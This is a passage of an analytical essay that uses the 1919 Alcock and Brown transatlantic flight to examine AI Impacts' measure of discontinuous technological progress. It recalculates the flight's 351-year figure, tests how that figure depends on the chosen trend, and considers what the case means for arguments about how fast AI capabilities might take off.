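# The 1919 Alcock and Brown flight as a case of discontinuous technological progress

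## The flight, the record it broke, and why AI researchers studied it

On 14 and 15 June 1919, the pilot John Alcock and his navigator, Arthur Whitten Brown, made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, from Newfoundland to Ireland. Ships had always been the fastest way across until then. Alcock and Brown averaged about 106 knots (122 miles an hour), roughly four times the speed of the record-holding ocean liner.

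The flight is one of ten events that stand out in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in technology by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI. The group calculated that the flight equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. It was collecting such cases because people who think about AI disagree over whether AI will make a similar jump.

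### The prize and the crossing

The flight was an entry in a newspaper competition. On 1 April 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 to the first person to fly between North America and Great Britain or Ireland, in either direction, within 72 continuous hours. Hartley's *Crossing the Atlantic in 1919, Part I* reprints the announcement. The paper's owner, Lord Northcliffe, had already offered prizes for flights across the English Channel and from London to Manchester. In *Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours*, Brown (1920) recalled that each of these contests looked impossible when it opened. He also doubted that they made economic sense, since a firm usually spent far more on its entry than the prize was worth, and he would have preferred the money to go straight into research. Hadaway's *A Transatlantic Tale* (2019) describes how the First World War halted the transatlantic contest, which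 resumed afterwards.

By May 1919 several British teams were sharing a hotel in St John's, Newfoundland, and looking for ground flat enough to take off from. Two of them tried to cross on 18 May in poor weather, after hearing that an American naval flying boat had reached the Azores. The flying boat was crossing in stages and was not part of the competition. Raynham and Morgan crashed during take-off. Hawker and Grieve got about half-way before engine trouble forced them down in the sea, but they survived. A third rival, the Handley Page company, was still making test flights when Alcock and Brown were ready to leave.

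Their aircraft was a Vickers Vimy, a twin-engined biplane that Vickers had designed to bomb Germany. By Brown's account it was the standard bomber, with extra petrol tanks in place of the bombs and bombing gear. This Day in Aviation's *14–15 June 1919* reprints a trade journal's description from that month, which lists 865 gallons of petrol and a range of 2,440 miles. An ordinary Vimy had a range of 835 miles.

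Alcock and Brown crossed the Newfoundland coast at 4:28 p.m. Greenwich time. Within an hour or so, the small propeller that drove the wireless generator had snapped off and fog had hidden the sea. Brown navigated largely by estimating speed and heading until shortly after midnight, when a gap in the clouds let him work out their position from two stars. Around sunrise they flew into a thick bank of cloud and could no longer tell which way was level. The Vimy stalled and spun down from nearly 4,000 feet, coming out of the cloud less than 100 feet above the waves. Snow and sleet followed, and for about an hour ice jammed the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control an aircraft's roll. At 8:40 a.m. they landed near Clifden in a bog they had mistaken for a field, and the Vimy ended up on its nose.

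In his own book, Brown describes kneeling on top of the fuselage to wipe snow off a fuel gauge. Popular versions of the story instead say he climbed out onto the wings to clear ice from the engines.

The figures that matter for the record also come from Brown. He gave 16 hours 28 minutes in the air and 15 hours 57 minutes from coast to coast, over 1,680 nautical miles, for an average of 105 to 106 knots. Most accounts, including the University of Cambridge's *The first non-stop transatlantic air crossing*, give the distance as 1,890 ordinary miles, which is slightly shorter than Brown's figure and would lower the average to about 103 knots.

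The wind made a larger difference. Brown attributed much of the speed to a strong following wind, and Alcock telegraphed from Clifden that the winds were "favorable all the way". The Science Museum's *Alcock and Brown's Vickers Vimy Biplane* lists a cruising speed of 90 miles an hour, or 78 knots. If the Vimy held that speed through the air, the wind supplied about a quarter of its speed over the ocean. Even in still air, it would have been three times as fast as the best liner.

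### The Blue Riband

Brown had travelled to Newfoundland by way of Halifax on the *Mauretania*, the ship whose record he would soon beat. The captain gave him free access to the bridge and much advice about navigation.

The *Mauretania* held the Blue Riband, the unofficial title of the passenger liner with the record average speed across the Atlantic in regular service. The title was based on speed rather than crossing time because ships took routes of different lengths. Each direction had its own record, since westbound ships sailed against the Gulf Stream and the prevailing weather. No official body kept a list of holders, so historians later compiled one from company archives and press reports. They usually start it in 1838, when the steamships *Sirius* and *Great Western* raced to New York.

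*Sirius* averaged 8.03 knots. In September 1909 the *Mauretania* averaged 26.06 knots, and she held the record for twenty years, according to Co-Curate's *Mauretania*. The westbound list has fifty entries from *Sirius* to the *Mauretania*, and the largest single increase was a knot and a half, by the *Oregon* in 1884. By the *Mauretania*'s time, speed had become expensive. The British government lent the Cunard Line £2.5 million and paid it £150,000 a year to get her and her sister ship built, while some rival lines gave up on the record and sold comfort instead.

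This is a good trend to measure a jump against because it is long, dense and fairly steady. It is less obvious that the Vimy belongs in it, since the plane was a bomber that carried two men across once, in an open cockpit. AI Impacts settled this in its case study of transatlantic passenger travel by tracking crossing speed (the average speed over a whole Atlantic crossing) for any real system that could "with high probability" have delivered a living person. The group took its figures for 1841 to 1909 from the Blue Riband list and its later figures from aircraft.

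One could question "high probability", since only one of the three teams that had set out from St John's for the prize by mid-June arrived, and it had come within 100 feet of the sea on the way. But that team did cross with two people aboard, so it would be odd to leave the flight out.

### What AI Impacts wanted to know

AI Impacts published the first version of its investigation in February 2015 and offered a bounty that year for examples of sudden technological progress. The main results came out in April 2020. Grace (2020) summarised them in *Discontinuous progress in history* and credited the research to many people at the group over the years, especially Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

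The group wanted to learn whether AI is likely to improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, or to cause abrupt change in something else that matters, such as the share of the world's wealth held by one owner. The answer affects which future scenarios are plausible, and therefore which research and precautions are worth the effort now. People also disagreed about the question, and evidence might settle some of that disagreement.

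AI Impacts looked to history to find out how common large jumps are in measures of technological progress, and whether anything predicts where they occur. For example, jumps might be more common in fields that depend on new concepts, or a trend that has jumped once might be likely to jump again. The frequency of past jumps gives a base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases, and so a starting estimate for AI. Evidence specific to AI can then raise or lower that estimate. Some of that evidence comes from the historical cases. If someone argues that AI will jump for a certain reason, it is worth checking whether past technologies jumped when the same reason applied.

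AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI across the board) found no argument convincing enough to put the chance of a large jump in AI above a very low base rate. The group still considered the question open, because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

The researchers define a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and they measure its size by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a record has been rising by one unit a year and then rises by thirty units in a single year, the new value is twenty-nine years early, which makes it a discontinuity of twenty-nine years. Counting in years lets one compare progress in bridges with progress in explosives, even though the two are measured in different physical units.

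AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and large if it represents 100 years or more. The biggest step in seventy years of Blue Riband records, the *Oregon*'s gain of a knot and a half in 1884, equaled 10 years of progress, so it only just qualifies as moderate.

A large discontinuity does not always reflect a technological advance. The largest in the transatlantic series, at 1,465 years, is Columbus's second voyage in 1493, which was much quicker than his first. AI Impacts attributes this to factors other than technology, such as ordinary variation between voyages and a crew that now knew where it was going. The investigation therefore has a further category, the robust discontinuity, for those that a researcher judged to be a clear departure from a well-formed past trend. Grace says that this was her personal judgement. She also expected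 more careful work to change many details, perhaps including one or two of the events on the final list.

That list has ten events that were both large and robust. Besides the flight, it includes the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. The list is not a random sample of technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

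Taken literally, the flight's score of 351 years means that the previous trend would not have reached a crossing at 106 knots until about 2270. The group gives the same figure for its passenger and military payload trends, because a bomber that can carry two men across an ocean can also carry bombs.

### Why a discontinuity is not a fast takeoff

In discussions of AI, "takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people often confuse a discontinuous takeoff, in which progress jumps, with one that is fast but continuous, and it tries to separate the two.

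The difference arises because a discontinuity is always measured against the earlier trend. If a quantity has been doubling every year and continues to do so for another ten years, it grows about a thousandfold in that time, but its discontinuity is zero. A quantity that has grown by 1 per cent a year and then gains 50 per cent overnight has a discontinuity of about forty years, even though the gain is modest and may lead to no further progress.

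Computer chess is a real example of machines passing human level without a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts looked at the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, when programs went from losing to the world's best players to beating them easily. It found no discontinuity of even ten years. Progress was so smooth that, as Grace remarks, a single point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

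Another LessWrong post, *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, adds calendar time as a factor separate from whether progress breaks with its previous curve and how steep the curve is. Which factor is worrying depends on the danger being considered. If the danger is that people will have no time to correct mistakes, rapid progress in calendar time is bad whatever the curve looks like. Continuous progress would still help somewhat, because AI systems almost as capable as the dangerous one would already exist and might help correct the mistakes.

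If the worry is that one company or government will get so far ahead that nobody can stop it, a jump matters a great deal if it comes at or just before AGI, but mostly doesn't matter if it comes some time earlier. A continuous takeoff that happens within a short time falls somewhere in between, since a developer might build up a lead by keeping its progress secret for a few months.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, also from LessWrong, argues that a smooth takeoff might be faster than one with a sharp jump. If progress is smooth, AI is probably already helping to build better AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. A sharp jump near the end would tend to mean that nobody had seriously used AI to develop AI until late. The author holds this view only weakly, and it is a guess about how AI research would go, without historical data to support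 it. If it is right, evidence that technologies rarely advance in jumps would make a discontinuity in AI less likely without making a fast takeoff less likely.

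## How the figure of 351 years is calculated, and how far it depends on the choices made

Calculating how early the flight was requires a list of earlier crossing speeds and the rate at which they were rising. AI Impacts made several choices to get both, and most of them have fairly little effect on the result. The assumed shape of the earlier trend has a large effect. The flight was 351 years early if the ship records were rising linearly, but about 101 years early if they were rising exponentially.

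### What counts as a crossing

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* tracks the fastest average speed over the route each vessel took. It does not estimate how fast a ship might have been on a better route.

Comparing speeds instead of crossing times removes most of the effect of distance, which would otherwise exaggerate the Vimy's advantage. Alcock and Brown flew 1,680 nautical miles, while the *Mauretania* steamed 2,784 on its record run of 1909, from Queenstown in Ireland to the approaches to New York. The Vimy took less than a sixth of the liner's time but was only four times as fast.

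AI Impacts averages speed over the whole journey, including stops, so the American naval flying boat that crossed in stages a few weeks earlier does not hold the record. Grace notes that it took more than ten days, although its longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours. The *Mauretania* needed less than four and a half days. If AI Impacts had counted only time in the air, there would still have been a jump, but the flying boat would have made it slightly sooner.

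### Where the speeds come from

For the centuries before Columbus, the group had only rough evidence, such as the speeds of Viking ships and of objects drifting across the ocean. It started its search for discontinuities at Columbus's voyages because fairly detailed descriptions of them exist.

The series is weakest for the next three and a half centuries. The best source AI Impacts found was a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. The group used the distances between ports to calculate speeds for the trips that looked fastest, and found only three that set records. All three were so much faster than the rest that the group suspected either errors or unusual ships and circumstances. If the ships were unusual, vessels in other trades had probably gone faster still, and the group had no data on those. AI Impacts therefore did not measure discontinuities between 1493 and 1841.

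The Blue Riband speeds, from 1841 to 1909, come from Wikipedia. AI Impacts did not verify any of its data, but it considers these records relatively accurate and complete, because shipping lines wanted the title and the records come close together. Its main concern is that some other kind of vessel might have crossed faster than the liners.

That gap would have to be very wide to eliminate the jump. If a warship had crossed at 35 knots at the beginning of 1918 and been left off the list, the old trend would be steeper and the last record higher, but the flight would still be about 224 years ahead of a straight-line trend.

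The group collected the aircraft records from various places and stopped when a moderate search found no more. Speeds from after 1919 do not affect the 1919 result, which depends only on what came before.

### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. AI Impacts converts the gain over the previous record into years of progress at the old rate, then subtracts the years that passed since that record. Because of the subtraction, catching up all at once after a century-long stall does not count as a discontinuity.

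If the old trend was linear, meaning that it added the same number of knots each year, the formula is:

discontinuity = (new speed − old record) ÷ yearly gain − years since the old record

If it was exponential, meaning that it grew by the same percentage each year, the formula uses natural logarithms (ln):

discontinuity = ln(new speed ÷ old record) ÷ yearly growth rate − years since the old record

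To find the yearly gain, the group chooses a period and takes the average rate between the first and last points in it, rather than fitting a line through all the records. For the flight, the period starts with the *Britannia*, a Cunard paddle steamer that averaged 10.98 knots from Halifax to Liverpool in August 1841, and ends with the *Mauretania*'s 26.06 knots in September 1909. Treating these years as a separate trend makes sense because the record rose about fifteen times as fast as it had between 1493 and 1841.

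Once the period and the shape of the trend are chosen, the calculation does not use the dozens of records in between. One advantage is that historians' disagreements about a few Blue Riband entries, such as the *Scotia*'s record of 1863, cannot change the result.

The case study gives only the final figure, so the steps below are a reconstruction. They use the same speeds and dates as the group's own workings and produce the same figure.

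- The record rose by 15.08 knots in 68.1 years, or 0.2213 knots a year.
- The flight beat the record by 79.94 knots, which would have taken 361.1 years at that rate.
- The *Mauretania*'s record was 9.7 years old by June 1919, which leaves 351.4 years.

The table in the case study lists 351 years, but the text below it has 352. Dating the flight to the start of 1919 instead of mid-June gives 351.9, so the 352 may be left over from an earlier calculation that used the less precise date.

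With an exponential trend, the same two ships give a growth rate of 1.27 per cent a year. Going from 26.06 to 106 knots at that rate takes 110.6 years, and subtracting 9.7 years leaves 100.9. This is much lower than 351 years because a fixed percentage adds more knots as ships get faster. Growth of 1.27 per cent adds 0.33 knots a year at 26 knots, but would add 1.27 knots a year at 100 knots.

### Was the trend a straight line?

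AI Impacts researchers judged the shape of each trend themselves, guided by some rules of thumb. They expected trends to be linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. They tended to call a trend linear if it did not curve upwards, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

In its workings for 1919, the group gave a weight of 35 per cent to an exponential trend and 65 per cent to a linear one. The published figure of 351 years is the result for the linear trend, the likelier of the two. The group also calculated two kinds of weighted average of the linear and exponential results, which come to 264 and 227 years. Either would arguably have been a better headline figure, because it would have reflected the group's doubt about the shape of the trend.

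The ship records look more exponential than linear. In October 1875, halfway through the period, the record stood at 15.4 knots. A straight line from the *Britannia* to the *Mauretania* gives 18.5 knots at that date, and an exponential curve gives 16.9. Both are too high, but the line's error is about twice as large.

Comparing the two halves of the period gives the same impression. The yearly gain rose from 0.13 knots before October 1875 to 0.31 knots after it, while the growth rate rose from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent. In the westbound records alone, the yearly gain doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 knots, but the growth rate rose only from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent. The trend clearly curved upwards, so the exponential seems to be the better choice under AI Impacts' own rules.

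A later record favours the straight line over the exponential. The last liner to take the Blue Riband, the *United States*, averaged 35.59 knots in July 1952. Extending the straight line from 1909 to that month gives 35.5 knots, while extending the exponential gives 44.8.

This is less decisive than it looks, because two world wars and a depression interrupted the building of fast liners, and by 1952 the contest for speed was moving to the air. The method is also meant to compare a new record with what people could have expected beforehand, and someone who studied the ship records in 1919 would have had somewhat better grounds for expecting exponential growth than linear growth. The linear choice is defensible, but 351 years is close to the top of the reasonable range.

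### Changing the other choices

The table below changes one choice at a time and keeps everything else as AI Impacts had it. The results are new calculations using the group's formulas, except for the linear figure in the first row.

| Choice | Years early, linear trend | Years early, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' choices: trend from 10.98 knots in 1841, flight at 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
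| Eastbound ship records only | 355 | 102 |
| Westbound ship records only | 326 | 88 |
| Trend starts in October 1875, at 15.37 knots | 244 | 81 |
| Trend starts with Columbus's second voyage in 1493, at 5.8 knots | about 1,630 | about 380 |
| Flight at 100 knots | 324 | 96 |
| Flight at 78 knots, the Vimy's cruising speed without wind | 225 | 77 |

The rows on direction are included because AI Impacts mixed eastbound and westbound crossings. The *Britannia* was sailing east in 1841 and the *Mauretania* west in 1909, and ships were usually faster going east. Since the Vimy also flew east, the fairest comparison is with eastbound ships, whose record in 1919 was the *Mauretania*'s 25.88 knots. Using eastbound records changes the result by only a few years.

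The start date of the trend matters much more. Starting in 1493 includes centuries of very slow progress under sail, which lowers the average yearly gain and makes the flight look much further ahead of the trend. Few people in 1919 would have forecast the speed of ships that way, after nearly eighty years of faster progress with steam. A start in 1875 is easier to defend, because AI Impacts begins a new trend when progress seems to have sped up, and this arguably happened again in the 1870s or 1880s.

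Some accounts give the flight's speed as 115 miles an hour, or 100 knots, which is 1,890 miles divided by the full 16 hours 28 minutes in the air instead of the coast-to-coast time. Using this figure makes little difference. Subtracting the tailwind makes a larger difference, but it holds the flight to a stricter standard than the ships, whose record speeds include any help from wind and current.

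Every linear result in the table is well over 100 years, so if the earlier trend is treated as linear, the flight is a large discontinuity whatever other choices are made. With an exponential trend, the result is borderline. AI Impacts' own choices give 101 years, but a slightly lower flight speed or a different set of ship records gives less than 100, which would make the discontinuity moderate. Its classification as large therefore depends a good deal on the choice of a linear trend.

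### Why the jump still counts as robust

AI Impacts judges a discontinuity's robustness separately from its size because the formula for size gives a number even when the past trend is too short, sparse or noisy to be much help in predicting what comes next. In such cases a new record can be decades ahead of the best guess without being very surprising. Grace adds that the more ambiguous a trend is, the larger a jump has to be to fall clearly outside it.

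The flight passes this test easily. The Vimy beat the record by 80 knots, more than fifty times the largest single increase in the Blue Riband list.

For the flight to represent less than ten years of progress, and so not count as a discontinuity, the ship record would have had to be growing by about 7 per cent a year. It did not reach even 3 per cent a year over any ten-year stretch between 1841 and 1909. People can reasonably disagree about whether the flight was 80 or 350 years early, but no reasonable reading of the ship records makes it less than ten.

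The other discontinuities in the passenger series are less convincing, and Grace counted none of them as robust. The *Oregon*'s ten-year discontinuity in 1884 could be ordinary variation between records. Four later aircraft produced discontinuities of 19 to 25 years: the Focke-Wulf Condor in 1938, the Lockheed Constellation in 1945, Concorde in 1973 and the SR-71 spy plane in 1974. By then the trend consisted of a handful of flights, and AI Impacts found no records in the fifteen years before Concorde.

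Columbus's second voyage is the clearest example of a huge score that means very little. The earlier trend had only two points, an estimate of 2.72 knots for about the year 1000 and the 3.29 knots of his first voyage in 1492. The record had apparently risen by about half a knot in five centuries, so when the second voyage averaged 5.8 knots, the gain of two and a half knots counted as 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate. That figure assumes exponential growth, and a straight line through the same two points would give roughly 2,200 years.

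AI Impacts points out that the first voyage would probably not have been a record if the history of crossings were longer. The case study calls the flight the "largest discontinuity we noted", which contradicts its own table unless one leaves out Columbus, whose gain had little to do with technology.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* also gives a figure of 351 years, but this is not independent support, because the group used the same speeds for both trends until the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Across all its trends, AI Impacts counted fourteen large robust discontinuities, which came from ten events. The flight is one of those events and accounts for two of the discontinuities.

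## Why the record jumped when aircraft speed did not

The Vimy was not especially fast for an aeroplane of 1919. Racing aircraft had passed its cruising speed of 90 miles an hour by 1912, and in September 1913 a French monoplane reached 127 miles an hour, faster than Alcock and Brown's average even with a tailwind. But unlike earlier aeroplanes, the Vimy could carry enough fuel to fly 1,900 miles. Grace explains the jump in the record by this difference between speed and range.

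### The range threshold

An aircraft's speed can affect the Atlantic crossing record only if its range exceeds the width of the ocean (the range threshold). On Grace's account, aircraft improved gradually in both speed and range, but the gains in speed did not affect the record until aircraft could fly far enough to cross. The record then reflected years of those gains at once.

The record lists for the period fit this well.

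| Date | Fastest aeroplane so far (mph) | Longest flight so far (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 38 | 24 |
| 1908 | 40 | 77 |
| 1910 | 68 | 363 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 |
| June 1919 | 163 | 1,884 (the Vimy) |

Both columns rise quickly, but neither has a break in 1919 comparable to the one in the Atlantic record. Between 1905 and 1913 the fastest aeroplanes gained about 11 miles an hour each year, more than forty times the yearly gain of the liners. The Vimy beat the *Mauretania* by 92 miles an hour. At their earlier rates, ships would have needed 361 years to gain that much, and aeroplanes only about eight.

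The war probably affected when aircraft reached the threshold, but it is hard to say whether it hastened or delayed this. Early engines were too weak and unreliable to lift the fuel for an ocean crossing. Wartime demand for bombers helped improve them, and the weight of the heaviest aeroplane more than tripled between 1914 and 1918. But the war also suspended the contest, so anyone with an aircraft capable of the crossing in 1918 had little reason to try.

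Grace tests the explanation by imagining that range had never been an obstacle. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, a speed the record-holding liner reached in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a discontinuity.

The size of the jump depends on when aircraft can first fly far enough to cross the ocean, as a hypothetical case (not from Grace's post) shows. Suppose aircraft speed rose in a straight line from the Flyer's 26 knots in December 1903 to the Vimy's 106 knots in June 1919, and aircraft became able to cross the ocean halfway through, in 1911. The first crossing would then have been at about 66 knots. By AI Impacts' formula, it would have been about 180 years early on the linear trend, roughly half the actual figure, and 71 years early instead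 of 101 on the exponential trend. On the linear trend, each additional year before the first crossing adds about 22 years to the jump.

Even without the threshold, the record would not have been smooth. The Wrights' 1905 machine flew at 38 miles an hour, or 33 knots. If the 1903 Flyer had set an Atlantic record of 26 knots, the 1905 machine would have beaten it by about 29 years' worth of progress at the ships' rate. Other aircraft would have produced further jumps until a researcher decided that a new, steeper trend had begun. So the threshold seems to have combined several moderate discontinuities into one large one.

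### The same aircraft on a different measure

Airspeed records are a useful comparison because pilots set them over short courses, where range hardly matters. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956, when a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, was 19 years ahead of the trend. The series shows nothing comparable in 1919, and the Vimy does not appear in it because other aircraft were faster.

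The lack of jumps in airspeed is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds. The trend was rising so fast that speed could increase quite a lot without counting as a jump. At the pre-war rate of 11 miles an hour a year, an aircraft would have had to beat the record by more than 110 miles an hour to be ten years ahead of the trend, which in 1913 would have meant nearly doubling the record. The rate of progress also changed sharply later. AI Impacts calculates an average gain of 16 miles an hour a year up to the record before the Fairey Delta 2, and 129 a year from then until 1965. Still, if the Atlantic record had jumped because aeroplanes suddenly became faster, the airspeed series should have a jump at about the same time, and it doesn't.

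### Missiles, cables and journeys round the world

Another large jump in transatlantic speed came in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7 became the first intercontinental missile to pass a test. Until then, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the ocean was by piloted aircraft. AI Impacts puts the missile's speed at roughly 10,000 knots and the discontinuity at about 500 years.

A ballistic missile needs a minimum speed to cover a given distance. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its maximum range is the square of that speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing needs a forward speed of about 7,000 knots. According to AI Impacts, to be less than a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, the missile would have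 needed a forward speed under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

An aeroplane has a much lower minimum, if it has one at all. It can cross slowly if it carries enough fuel, so the size of the 1919 jump depended on how fast aircraft were by then. Grace points out that even the missile jump was not inevitable, because aeroplanes might have become as fast before rockets could cross the ocean. The jump happened because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and had to be very fast to cross at all. Someone who followed both trends could have predicted it.

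Telegraph cables seem to fit the pattern too, although Grace does not make this argument about them. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable that stops halfway across the ocean delivers no messages. When the first complete cable opened in 1858, the speed of a short message across the Atlantic jumped by 2,085 years of progress, by AI Impacts' count. Four of the ten events on the group's list of large robust discontinuities come from measures of speed across the Atlantic: the flight, the missile and the first two cables. This is some evidence that the ocean's width matters, but the events are hardly independent tests, since the group chose to study three closely related measures on the same route.

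Switching from ships to aircraft made much less difference to journeys round the world. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation by Nuño Sempere, examines the record time for circling the Earth. The move to aircraft in 1931 cut 13 days from a record that had been falling by about a day a year, a discontinuity of 11 years. If every halving of the time is instead treated as equal progress, the discontinuity is 40.5 years.

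One likely reason is that round-the-world travellers can land, refuel or change to a train, so an aircraft can be useful to them long before it can fly the whole way. The old record was also improving quickly, which makes any jump smaller when measured in years. Sempere found a much larger discontinuity in 1870, when liners and trains replaced long expeditions. It was 740 or 1,986 years, depending on the method, but he has more confidence in the 1931 figure because the data are much better between 1870 and 1961.

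### New machines and neglected measures

AI Impacts also suggests that the flight was a "relatively fundamental change" in how people crossed the ocean, and takes this as support for the idea that discontinuities go with fundamental technological progress. This is true in that a better steamship would not have quadrupled the record. But the aeroplane was over fifteen years old by 1919, so its novelty doesn't explain why the jump came then.

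A new kind of machine may be needed for a jump like that of 1919, but it isn't enough. Jet airliners began crossing the Atlantic in 1958, and none of AI Impacts' seven discontinuities in passenger speed dates from that year. Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth by rocket was only one year ahead of the linear trend in round-the-world times, or 27.5 years ahead on the version that counts halvings.

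The group also suggests that jumps are more likely in measures that get less attention. Shipping lines cared a great deal about crossing speed, and their record rose in small steps. The record mattered less in the age of flight, and it rose in larger steps. AI Impacts mentions that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used a 1965 aircraft and seems to have been fairly spontaneous, so somebody could probably have set the record years earlier.

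Although several teams were competing for a famous prize in 1919, crossing speed was in one sense a neglected measure for aeroplanes. The prize was for crossing within 72 hours, which on Alcock and Brown's route required an average of only 23 knots, slower than the *Mauretania*. The competitors needed range and reliability, and the speed record was a by-product. More attention to speed would not have brought the record forward much, though, because the obstacle was range. AI Impacts itself says that the evidence only weakly supports the idea that discontinuities are more likely in neglected measures.

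### The other crossings of 1919

Aircraft crossed the Atlantic by three different methods within about two months, and comparing them helps show how much depended on the Vimy. The American flying boat NC-4 left the United States on 8 May and reached England 23 days later, after six stops. It was a new kind of machine for the crossing, and a line of naval ships guided it, but the stops kept its average speed well below a liner's.

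Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve might have taken the record first if their Sopwith's single engine had lasted. If they had matched the Vimy's speed, the record would have jumped by almost the same amount four weeks earlier. The Handley Page team was also close to ready, so a large jump in 1919 did not depend on Alcock and Brown alone. It was not certain either, because most of the attempts failed.

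The British airship R34 is a better test, because it had the range but was much slower. National Museums Scotland records that it left East Fortune, near Edinburgh, on 2 July and landed on Long Island 108 hours later. The *Mauretania*'s record run had taken just under 107 hours, on a shorter route. R34's return flight was quicker, at 75 hours 3 minutes according to Papers Past's *R34'S RETURN*, a newspaper report from that July that mentions a favourable wind. The Spectator (1919) also gives 75 hours. This Day in Aviation gives 73 hours 3 minutes, which may be an error.

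The official distance for the return was 3,814 miles, an average of 44 knots over 75 hours. If no aeroplane had crossed first, R34 would have been about 72 years ahead of the linear trend for ships and 32 years ahead of the exponential one, a moderate discontinuity either way. Using the shorter time would add only a few years.

Even then, an aeroplane flying at 106 knots later that summer would have caused a second jump. It would have come about 280 years early at the ships' rate of progress, or 145 years early if the trend included R34's record. The order of the crossings therefore affects how the progress divides into jumps, but whatever the order, an aeroplane crossing at about the Vimy's speed would have produced a large jump on a linear trend.

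### Records and ordinary journeys

Almost nobody could cross the Atlantic at the new speed. No aeroplane repeated the non-stop crossing until Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in May 1927, and he averaged about 94 knots, slower than Alcock and Brown. Regular passenger crossings by air began with an airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, in October 1928. In 1936 the *Hindenburg* took 43 to 78 hours, depending largely on direction, and a one-way ticket cost $400. Pan American started an aeroplane service in the summer of 1939, twenty years after the Vimy's flight, using flying boats that stopped on the way, but the Second World War soon interrupted it. By January 1946 the airline was flying from New York to London five days a week, in a scheduled 17 hours 40 minutes.

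This is why liners went on competing for speed until 1952. For most of the time between the wars, the fastest liner offered the quickest crossing an ordinary passenger could book, apart from a few airship flights. That changed after 1945. By September 1947, five years before the *United States* set the last liner record, airlines offered about a hundred westbound flights a week.

Measuring regular service instead of records would probably delay the jump rather than remove it. A passenger aeroplane must carry a paying load and arrive reliably, as well as have the range to cross, and by the time aeroplanes could do all that, they had become even faster. Pan American's 1939 flying boats cruised at 188 miles an hour, more than four times the speed of even the *United States*, although refuelling stops reduced this advantage. The airships would make the change somewhat more gradual.

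Steamships had gone through a similar delay. Hatton (2023), in *Time on the Crossing*, matched departure and arrival dates for thousands of emigrant voyages from Liverpool to New York. The *Great Western* had crossed in 16 days in 1838, but the average emigrant voyage did not fall to 16 days until 1869. By 1913 the average was about eight days, while the fastest ships could cross in five.

Most of that improvement came from emigrants switching from sail to steam, since neither kind of ship became much faster during the switch. In 1863 sailing ships still made just over half of the voyages in Hatton's sample, and the median crossing took 30 days. A year later steamships made most of the voyages and the median had fallen to 17 days, although the average steamship crossing still took about 15. By AI Impacts' formula, that drop equals roughly eleven years of progress at the rate since 1853.

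## What the case contributes to arguments about a fast AI takeoff

The flight adds little to arguments about a fast AI takeoff as one more case in a count of how often technologies jump. It is more useful as an example of how a jump can happen, because the mechanism suggests what to look for in AI.

### How often trends jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve (32 per cent) had one that was both large and robust. The group counted 88 discontinuities, but only 14 of them, from ten events, were large and robust.

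Which of the group's figures makes the best base rate for AI depends on the question:

- **Will the next record be a jump?** On average, 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities.
- **Will AI pass some particular level, such as human level, in the middle of a jump?** On average, 14 per cent of a trend's total progress came from large robust discontinuities. This figure is higher because a single jump can cover a lot of ground.
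- **Will AI jump at some point in its history?** The 32 per cent is closest to this, but it mixes trends that cover a few years with trends that cover thousands. A jump long before human level would also count, though it might not matter much.

All three figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts collected suggested cases of sudden progress, looked into them briefly and gathered data on the promising ones. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the data covered only a short period of some trends, so the group may have missed jumps outside that period.

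The ten events are not independent either, since four of them come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Without those three trends, 9 of the remaining 35 would have a large robust discontinuity, or 26 per cent instead of 32. Leaving out only the flight gives 11 of 38, or 29 per cent, because the missile would still give the military payload trend a large robust discontinuity. The base rate therefore hardly depends on whether the flight was 351 years early or 101.

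When AI Impacts judged the arguments for a jump around AGI unconvincing, it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the group later received better suggestions, and it found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

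The group had rejected several arguments for a fast AI takeoff partly because jumps in technological progress are rare. This case makes that reason somewhat weaker, though it doesn't make the arguments convincing.

### A less selective list

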